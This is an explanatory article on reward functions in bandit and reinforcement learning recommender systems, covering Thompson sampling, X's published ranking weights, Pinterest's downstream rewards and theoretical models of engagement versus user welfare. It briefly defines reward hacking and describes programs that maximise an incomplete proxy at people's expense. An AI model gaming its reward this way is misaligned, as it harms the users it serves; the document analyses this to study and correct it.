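# Reward functions in bandit and reinforcement learning systems and their effects on people's welfare

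## How bandits and reinforcement learners use a reward

A reward function is the rule that turns what happened after an action into a number. Bandit and reinforcement learning systems are computer programs that act repeatedly, receive that number each time, and adjust their behaviour to raise it. Websites use them to choose headlines, adverts and songs. Researchers have applied them to medical treatment and teaching, and AI companies train chatbots with them. People design the reward function, and the program finds, by trial and error, a way of acting that scores well on it. Whether the people affected are better off depends on how closely the number follows their interests, which the learning method does not check.

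Such a program learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The simplest such program in wide use is the contextual bandit, which treats each decision as separate from the next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who has to spend money to learn which of several machines pays best.

### One round of a contextual bandit

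Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built a bandit to choose stories for a news panel on Yahoo's front page. In each round, the program first receives the context, a list of numbers describing the visitor (past activity, demographic details) and each candidate article. It then picks an article based on earlier rounds and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Finally, it uses the context, action and reward to update its estimates. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show, because nobody can tell whether that visitor would have clicked on them.

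This method used clicks as its reward, and on logs of more than 33 million events it drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context.

In symbols, the program looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t)$$

where x is the context in round t, a is the action, R is the reward, T is the number of rounds and E stands for the average over chance. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends this as a convenient model of engagement problems on the internet. It also shows that the task comes down mostly to prediction, because a program that forecasts rewards well will choose well. Many engineers who run such systems never use the word "bandit". A site that predicts clicks, shows the likeliest item and learns from the result is running one all the same.

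People decide what counts as the reward, R in the formula. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the outcome that the program observes from the reward, which is a function of that outcome and represents somebody's preferences. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives an example from a popular music streaming service, where the outcome is how long a user streams the recommended content. The reward is 1 if the user streams for at least 30 seconds and 0 if not, so a listener who stops after 31 seconds counts the same as one who plays everything to the end. The paper tries other definitions of success, fitted to the type of listener and content, and estimates that they would raise the stream rate by over 25%.

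### Exploration and regret

A program that always takes the action with the best record so far can get stuck on one that isn't the best. Russo and colleagues simulate three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose the program starts with the worst action and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action later falls towards 70%, but its estimates for the two untried actions stay at the initial guess of 50%, so it never tries them. To avoid this, the program has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that does not look best.

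Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933 and from the problem of allocating patients in clinical trials, is one rule for doing so. With yes-or-no rewards it works as follows:

- The program keeps two counts for each action, α for successes and β for failures, and usually starts both at 1.
- In each round it draws a random success rate for every action from a beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 whose average is α/(α+β) and which narrows as the counts grow.
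- It takes the action with the highest draw.
- It adds 1 to that action's α after a success, or 1 to its β after a failure.

An action with little data has a wide curve, so the number drawn from it is sometimes high enough to earn the action another trial. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two actions have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling then picks the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. More trials of the second would be a waste, because the existing data already make it almost certain that the first is better.

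Exploring costs something, and regret is the measure of the cost. It is the reward that the best possible choices would have earned, minus the reward that the program did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

Here a* is the action with the highest expected reward in round t. When there is a context, regret is measured against the best policy rather than the best single action, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains, because different visitors may need different articles. A good algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret here means lost reward, not anyone's feelings. Both halves of the formula use the same r, so regret cannot include an outcome that the reward leaves out.

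### States and the discount factor

Using a contextual bandit means assuming that today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation. That may be close enough to true for a news site where each visitor is someone new. It is doubtful for a video app that the same person opens every evening, because what the app shows can change what that person watches next and whether they come back.

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the key difference is that a reinforcement learner, unlike a bandit, aims to control how the contexts develop, which is why the field calls them states. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this applies to recommendations. The state is the sequence of items the user has interacted with so far, and the action is to recommend one more item. The user's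 response, such as a skip, click or purchase, supplies the reward, and the state is then updated.

The program now has to weigh a reward today against rewards later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard device, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

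with s for the state. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a click today. At γ = 0.5 it counts for a thousandth, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Murphy also offers a more concrete reading, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends after any given step. A γ of 0.99 then corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. That might be a few evenings of short videos, or more than three months of daily text messages, so the same setting can give a program very different spans over which to influence someone.

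The approach relies on what Murphy, following the computer scientist Richard Sutton, calls the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Murphy leaves open whether this is true, since that depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, a designer still has to find the right number and measure it. If the number is wrong, the program may successfully maximise it and produce something nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when the program raises the reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose.

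### One algorithm, two headlines

The choice of reward can change which option a system favors, as an invented example shows. A news site has two headlines for the same slot. Headline A draws clicks from 12% of visitors, but only 30% of those who click are glad they did. Headline B draws clicks from 8% of visitors, and 75% of those who click are glad they did.

| Per 10,000 visits | Headline A | Headline B |
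|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,200 | 800 |
| Readers glad they clicked | 360 | 600 |
| Readers who clicked and were not glad | 840 | 200 |

Suppose the site runs Thompson sampling with a reward of 1 per click. After 1,000 visits to each headline, with typical luck, A has 120 clicks and B has 80. From there, the algorithm draws a higher value for A than for B more than 99 times in 100, and the site settles on A. Suppose an engineer then changes one line of the program, leaving the algorithm the same, so that the reward is 1 only when a reader clicks and is glad of it. The same visits now give A 36 successes and B 60. The algorithm draws a higher value for B about 99 times in 100, and the site settles on B.

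Regret is low in both cases. With clicks as the reward, a program that always shows A has zero regret, while one that always shows B has a regret of 400 clicks per 10,000 visits. But the program that shows A leaves the site with 240 fewer glad readers than it could have had, because regret measures success only by the chosen reward. A better algorithm or more data would only get the site to A sooner, and information about each visitor would only let the program find the headline that visitor is most likely to click.

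B can also win under a reward that includes clicks. A designer could add the two signals together with weights, and B would come out ahead once a glad reader earns a bonus worth more than one and two-thirds clicks. A reinforcement learner with only clicks as its reward might also learn to choose B, if glad readers return and click more in later weeks. That link between gladness and later clicks isn't guaranteed, so the designer would have to check that it holds.

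### Engagement, satisfaction, wellbeing and welfare

A reward could track several things, including clicks and gladness. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as a set of user behaviours that occur in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Examples are clicking, watching, replying and sharing. But these behaviours may not always correlate with value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

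Retention is whether users keep coming back over days or months. It can move in the opposite direction to engagement, at least for a while. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the company reported that clicks fell in the short term while retention rose in the long term. Retention is still a measure of behaviour, though, and people also return to things out of habit.

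Satisfaction is a person's own judgment of an item or service, so the glad readers in the example are satisfied. The usual way to learn whether people are satisfied is to ask them. Facebook, for instance, has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time.

Wellbeing concerns how well a person's life goes as a whole. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define it. Researchers often measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". Someone can be satisfied with each video they watch and still be worse off at the end of the month because they slept too little. A reward based on wellbeing is also delayed, because the outcomes take months or years to appear.

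Welfare is the benefit or harm to everyone affected, added up by some stated rule. This includes people who never use the product, such as a person who may be harmed by a false headline that pleases its readers. Some papers use the word more narrowly, for the net benefit to a single user. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines it as the benefit of an outing minus the time, money and effort of getting there. In the paper's example, a user crosses town through traffic to a highly rated restaurant and wishes they had gone to a nearby café, but the platform would still record the recommendation as accepted.

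### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. In the headline example, the readers have a revealed preference for A, based on their clicks, and a stated preference for B, based on their answers.

Platforms collect many orders of magnitude more data on behaviour than survey answers, and collecting it takes no effort from users. But Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour can misrepresent what people want, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. Uğurel and Yabe add temptation and the tendency to settle for the first acceptable option. Behaviour can also be a less accurate measure for some groups than for others. If older users read more slowly, a reward based on time spent on an article will overstate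 how much they liked it.

Survey answers also have faults. They vary with the wording and setting of the question, some people answer carelessly, and people tend to give answers that others would approve of. In the headline example, part of B's lead could come from readers who feel they ought to be glad they read a serious article. The example can assume the answers are accurate because its figures are invented. A real site would have to check whether its question measures what it is meant to, and only a small fraction of its readers would answer.

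### The standard deviation as a unit of effect

Studies of wellbeing use many questionnaires, so researchers need a common unit for the size of an effect. They usually use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. They compute it by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. An effect in SDs is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the SD.

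Suppose life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, and a change to a feed raises the average by 0.2 points. The effect is 0.1 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who started in the middle would move to about the 54th percentile of the original group. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th percentile.

Published effects of social media are often relatively small. Stray and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shakya and Christakis that followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall of 5% to 8% of an SD in self-reported mental health. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 47th or 48th percentile. One person would hardly notice the change, but it could add up to considerable harm across hundreds of millions of users. The size of an SD also depends on the group, so the same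 0.2-point gain could be 0.1 SD in one group and 0.2 SD in another whose scores vary half as much.

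## How engagement becomes a reward

Most large platforms score each item with a value model, a weighted sum of predicted user responses. For every post that a user might see, the program predicts the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top of the feed. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

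$$S = \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k$$

where p is the predicted probability of response k and w is its weight.

This score is an expected reward. If the platform counted w points each time a user gave response k, S would be the average number of points it could expect from showing the post. A feed sorted by S therefore does what a contextual bandit does when it isn't exploring, and the weights are its reward function. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but the weights are people's judgments about what each response is worth.

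### Two posts scored with published weights

Twitter, since renamed X, published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the ranking formula was the most important part of the release, and the first of its kind from a major social media platform. Twitter changed the formula's weights so often that it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately.

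Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). A report to the moderators had a weight of roughly −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

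Those numbers are now out of date. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X released a new set of working weights on 13 August 2026. The table applies the old and new weights to two invented posts. Post A is a joke that many people like, and post B is a provocative claim that people argue with.

| Response | Chance for A | Chance for B | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
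|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 2% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 3% | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | 0% | 0.05% | −369 | −234 |
| **Score of A** | | | 0.138 | 0.095 |
| **Score of B** | | | 0.246 | 0.058 |

The provocative post (B) ranks first with the 2023 weights, because its replies alone contribute 0.405 points. With the same predictions and the 2026 weights, its replies contribute 0.15 points and the joke ranks first. Small errors in a prediction can matter as much as the weights. If B's predicted chance of a report were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, its 2023 score would fall to 0.061 and the joke would rank first with those weights too.

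The change of weights affected real feeds less than the example suggests. Li and Gao applied the August 2026 weights to a simulation built from posts about the 2024 US election, and the order of the posts barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.995, where 1 means an identical order).

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the 2026 weights multiply one viewer's predicted chance of each response, not the number of likes or reports that a post has already received. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted chance is tiny, and without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

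### What X has published since 2023

X updated its public code in 2025, but Bekavac and Mayer found that this version sets all 30 of its named weights to 0.0 and that the working values are stored outside the release. Outsiders could therefore see which responses X predicts but not which ones it rewards. In January 2026, X published a new system built around Phoenix, a neural network based on the chatbot model Grok. The new system still computes a weighted sum of predictions, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported, but X did not say which user data it had trained the network on.

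Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by Business Insider, lists weights from X's August 2026 release. Copying a post's link adds 20 points, quoting the post or sharing it in a private message adds 5, and following the author adds 4. A mute subtracts 59 points, a tap on "not interested" 43 and a block 31. In 2023 Narayanan noted with approval that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore how long people pause over a post, since people linger on things they would never share. X now counts this attention, which users give without deciding to, at 0.004 points per predicted second. At that rate, 125 seconds add 0.5 points, the same as a like predicted with certainty.

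The sum is also not the final score. JOPR describes several adjustments that follow it:

- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that nobody fills the feed.
- Posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%.
- If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20.

X has kept changing these weights. *X AI Algorithm Update*, by Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the penalty for "not interested" rose in steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in a release after 24 November, and that a like now earns 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, because doubling every weight would double every score. The penalty has fallen slightly from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, but a follow is still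 worth 4 points, so the penalty has risen from about 11 times the weight of a follow to 14 times.

Publishing the weights also lets people see which reactions to aim for when they post. Mick reports that X now labels posts written to attract replies and that, according to X's description, predicted replies to such posts don't count. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active because one switch is missing from the public code.

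### What follows from adding responses together

When a score is a sum of responses, more of one kind can make up for less of another. With the 2023 weights, a 27 percentage point higher chance of a like raised a tweet's score as much as a 1 point higher chance of a reply. Li and Gao argue that adding responses together helps posts that people react to without much thought. They class likes and retweets as fast responses, and replies and quotes as slow ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes when the tweet linked to a low-credibility site, and 46% when it linked to a high-credibility site.

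Their simulation tested a different kind of formula, which scales down a post's whole score if the program predicts few replies and quotes. At a moderate setting, this reduced the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 5%. Changing the weights worked much less well. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74% widened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility tweets, and even setting the weights for likes and retweets to zero had only 7% of the new formula's effect.

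These results come from simulated users. The argument also depends on a reply being a sign of thought, which is doubtful because people also reply out of anger. Still, the simulation suggests that a designer who only adjusts weights is searching a narrow range of possible rewards.

### Four things a platform can maximise

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which came out of a workshop with participants from seven major platforms, distinguishes four levels of objective.

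| Level | What staff or the program compare | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Totals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback goal | Users with a team's new features against a random group without them, over 6 to 12 months | Change in views, active users and quality |
| Launch test | Users with and without one new feature, usually for 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
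| Ranking formula | Items that one user could see next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The program itself raises only the last of these, each time someone opens the feed. Staff pursue the other three by changing the formula and keeping the changes that do well. For example, an engineer might raise the weight on replies, see more replies in a two-week test and launch the change. Six months later, a comparison with a holdback group, whose feeds never got the change, might show that it has led fewer people to come back.

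The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Teams often have short-term engagement targets anyway, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. It is also hard to work out which weights in the ranking formula would maximise retention, so the formula can drift from the company's goal without anyone intending it.

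### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's 2012 change reduced clicks before retention rose, which shows that measures of engagement at different levels can conflict. A launch test that measured only clicks would have counted against the change.

A click happens before the viewer has seen the video, so it mostly rewards the title and thumbnail. Cunningham compares this to selling apples only by how they look, which would leave shops full of beautiful apples with no taste. Watch time depends on what happens after the click. Suppose a misleading thumbnail draws 12% of the people who see it, and they leave after 30 seconds on average. An honest one draws 8%, who stay for six minutes on average. The misleading video gets more clicks, but it averages only 3.6 seconds of viewing each time YouTube shows it, compared with 28.8 seconds for the honest one.

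Participants in the workshop had seen a similar pattern elsewhere. Responses that take longer, need more effort or show clearer intent tend to be better predictors of whether a user will stay. A long comment is a better sign than a short one, and following an account is a better sign than a like. Facebook also changed which behaviour it counted in 2018, when it turned to what it called "meaningful social interactions". There is no agreed list of which behaviours should count, though. The participants named bookmarking as a sign of high intent, but X, by Mick's reading, currently gives it no points.

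### Pinterest's rewards for what happens later

Watch time measures engagement with only one video. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has built rewards from the rest of the visit. Ideally, the company would give a recommendation a reward of 1 if the user returned within some period and 0 if not, and add up these rewards over time with a discount factor. In practice, returns are rare and delayed, and nobody can tell which of the hundreds of Pins a person saw brought them back.

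So the team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom were active on at least three days in each of the following two. Saving Pins, following a chain from one Pin to related ones, and exploring several topics in depth all predicted this increase. Light browsing across many topics also appeared to predict it, but the association turned negative once the team allowed for how many Pins each person had seen.

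The main reward adds up what the user does after opening a recommended Pin:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_i$$

Here r is the value of the user's i-th later action, which is positive for saves, downloads and screenshots, and γ is the discount factor. If γ were 0.9 and a save were worth 1, a recommendation would earn 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 points when the user saved the first and third Pins after it. Pinterest trains its ordinary ranking model to predict the later rewards and adds those predictions to the weighted sum alongside the immediate responses, rather than running a full reinforcement learner to maximise the discounted total.

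One further reward is a penalty when someone opens a Pin, leaves almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards. Another gives extra weight in training to Pins that a user engaged with and that are unlike their established interests.

In tests lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36%, time spent by 0.10% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The first version of the penalty treated any opening shorter than one second as a failure. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer measurement period, retention fell among less regular users, who tend to decide faster. With a half-second limit for that group, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

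The gains are small, but they come from randomised tests, which makes them better evidence than the team's finding that people return sooner after longer sessions. Keen users both stay longer and return sooner, so that pattern would appear even if session length had no effect. The standard for a "successful" session is also low, since one search or one opened Pin is enough. The team chose its rewards because they predict that occasional users will become frequent ones. The tests did not measure whether those people wanted to use Pinterest more.

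### Why companies keep engagement rewards

Companies keep these rewards largely because experiments show that they increase use of the product. The experiments usually compare the company's ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In a 2018 test, Facebook users with a mostly chronological feed spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

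Ranking by engagement also improves retention. Cunningham estimates that engagement-ranked feeds have 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run. Twitter gave retention as a reason publicly in TensorFlow (2019), writing that people have more conversations and are more likely to come back when they see the most relevant tweets first. Predicting engagement is also a well-defined technical problem, with plenty of data for checking the predictions. Judging quality is much vaguer, and Cunningham reports that engineers often resist it as paternalistic.

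These experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to engagement predictions, because the ranked feeds also used quality scores and many other rules. At Twitter, for instance, heuristics and other models influenced the final order, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). The chronological feeds also typically kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Filters could have made either feed more attractive, so the difference could overstate or understate the effect of engagement predictions.

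The tests also measured effects only on the people reading the feeds. If everyone switched, authors would reach different audiences and might post more or less. Cunningham expects such network effects to make the total loss larger, but these experiments did not estimate them. The experiments also did not compare engagement with another reward. A feed ranked by predicted engagement kept people longer than one with little ranking, but a feed ranked by something else might have kept them even longer.

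Time spent is also an ambiguous measure of benefit to users. A drop from 50 minutes a day on Facebook to 40 counts as a loss in these figures, whether the user would have spent the other ten minutes on friends' photographs or on posts they would have regretted reading.

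## Why more engagement can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model in which people stay longer either because they are getting more out of a product or because they find it hard to stop. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. In the model, the platform's goal is to make its users happy, not to earn advertising revenue, but it can observe only what they do.

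### A session with two selves

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares about the best use of the person's time. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants something from the feed.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants more.
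- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the average number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each item adds v and takes away W, so this phase is worth (v−W)/(1−q) on average.

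The second phase starts when the reflective self has had enough. The user would now like to leave, but does so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. There is one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which averages p/(1−p). These items bring the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected utility S, meaning the benefit to the reflective self:

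$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right)$$

Utility cannot fall below zero because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the reflective self expects a loss, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 5 units from them. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

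| p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises above 5/6, the user quits. At p = 0.9, for example, a session would last 14 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the user never starts one. If a platform raised p in small steps, sessions would grow steadily longer, and then users would quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions always gives users a utility of exactly zero.

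### When longer sessions are good news

Suppose the platform instead improves its content, keeping p at 0 and raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 2 to 2.1. The average session again doubles from 5 items to 10, but this time utility rises from 5 to 11. A platform that measured only average session length could not distinguish this change from the earlier one, which wiped out the benefit to users.

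More detailed records of session length would not solve the problem, because swapping p and q changes neither T nor the distribution of session lengths. With v at 4 and W at 1, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has a utility of 14, while a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 has a utility of 2, even though sessions average 6 items on both.

Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and q is 0.8 as before. As p goes from 0 to 0.55, utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 and sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. Utility then falls, returning to 5 at p = 0.8 and reaching zero near p = 0.9, where sessions last more than 14 items. A designer who refused every increase in moreishness would therefore miss the early gain, but continuing to raise p to lengthen sessions would eventually eliminate all of the utility.

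More engagement can mean less benefit even when people don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it is either more moreish than the most useful content or has a longer span and a lower value. The second case is like a long series of instructional videos that one short video could have replaced. With p at 0, raising the span q to 0.9 while lowering the value v from 2 to 1.2 doubles the session to 10 items but cuts utility from 5 to 2.

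On the other hand, if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Whether engagement is a good reward therefore depends on the content, and the answer could differ between science videos and celebrity gossip on the same platform.

### Evidence that session length leaves out

A platform can learn more by tracking how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest moreish content, because the reflective self controls the decision to visit. The platform can also suggest a break partway through the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while those staying only on impulse will tend to leave. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table's third row, they would answer five items, but the logs would show nine. Reducing unwanted time would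 be a poor reward by itself, though, because the most reliable way to eliminate it is to drive all users away.

Showing more thumbnails on a page makes an impulsive choice more likely, because any of them can trigger one. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of doing so, a page with five has a 67% chance. But more thumbnails also give people better options when they choose on reflection, so the best number depends on the content.

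The paper is purely theoretical, and it favors platforms by assuming that users correctly predict, on average, how a visit will turn out for them. Someone who expects a 6-item session and gets the 14-item one will open the app and end up worse off, so the floor at zero doesn't hold for them. The model also keeps people's tastes fixed, so it leaves out habits that a feed creates.

### Recommending to someone who is tempted

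*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models how a person chooses what to watch on a site such as Netflix or YouTube. Each item has two qualities, enrichment (its real value to that person) and temptation (its immediate appeal). The person picks the option that scores highest on the two combined. The options always include something outside the platform, such as sleeping, studying or gambling.

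Recommending whatever is most enriching may not solve the problem, because people may not follow the recommendation. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues propose to score each item by the benefit of what the person will end up doing if the platform recommends it:

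$$B(i) = P(i)\,e(i) + \bigl(1 - P(i)\bigr)\,e(o)$$

Here P(i) is the chance that the person chooses item i, e(i) is its enrichment, and e(o) is the average enrichment of what the person would do instead. The invented figures below apply the formula to two people, one who would otherwise gamble (enrichment 1) and one who would otherwise study for an exam (enrichment 8).

| Recommended item | Enrichment | Chance of choosing it | Score for the gambler | Score for the student |
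|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 9 | 10% | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 70% | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 90% | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The gambler should get the popular science show, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling. The student should get the lecture, mostly because it is easy to turn down in favour of studying. A system rewarded for clicks would recommend the cat video to both.

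The paper proves that choosing the item with the highest score in each round is the best strategy over any number of rounds, assuming the platform knows everything except the person's current outside option. In the model, an extra recommendation can also do harm. People who always chose what was best for them would ignore a bad option, but people who give in to temptation may choose it over something better. Exploration therefore has another drawback, because a wider range of items is more likely to include one that the person will regret choosing.

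In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people away from those alternatives. The method also did best in a test built on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens does not record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation does not affect ratings. Both tests simulated behavior using the model's own assumptions, so they are evidence that the method works if the model is right, but they do not show whether people behave as it assumes.

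A real platform would also have to find out what its users would otherwise be doing and how much they would benefit from it. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys for this. They expect the method to suit video sites better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

### Proxies that omit something people value

A reward can also fail because it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a program whose reward covers only some of the attributes people care about. Its example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two attributes because those are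 easier to measure.

Suppose the feed starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and wellbeing, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

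At first the reward and utility rise together, so an early test would support using the reward. Later, the program makes tiny gains in the reward by giving up things that people value highly. The last step raises the reward by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

The paper's main theorem is more drastic. Name any level of utility, however low, and any reward that omits at least one attribute. A program that keeps optimising that reward will eventually push utility below that level, provided certain conditions hold:

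- All the attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- Pushing any attribute far enough makes the situation either impossible or bad overall. This happens, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far before it reaches its minimum.

The first condition is plausible for a feed, since time spent on one post cannot be spent on another. The third is less certain, because a feed cannot become less diverse than a single topic, and that floor limits the damage, as in the table. Real platforms also stop, test and change their formulas, whereas the theorem concerns a program that optimises one fixed reward forever.

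Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse changing the formula as one remedy. They prove that utility keeps rising if people regularly switch the reward to whichever attributes matter most at the time, and if the program changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. The proof also assumes that the program never wastes resources. In the example, staff would have to start rewarding diversity and wellbeing around the second row. To know when, they would need some measure of these attributes, which they left out because they were hard to measure. A second remedy is to forbid the program to change the omitted attributes, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

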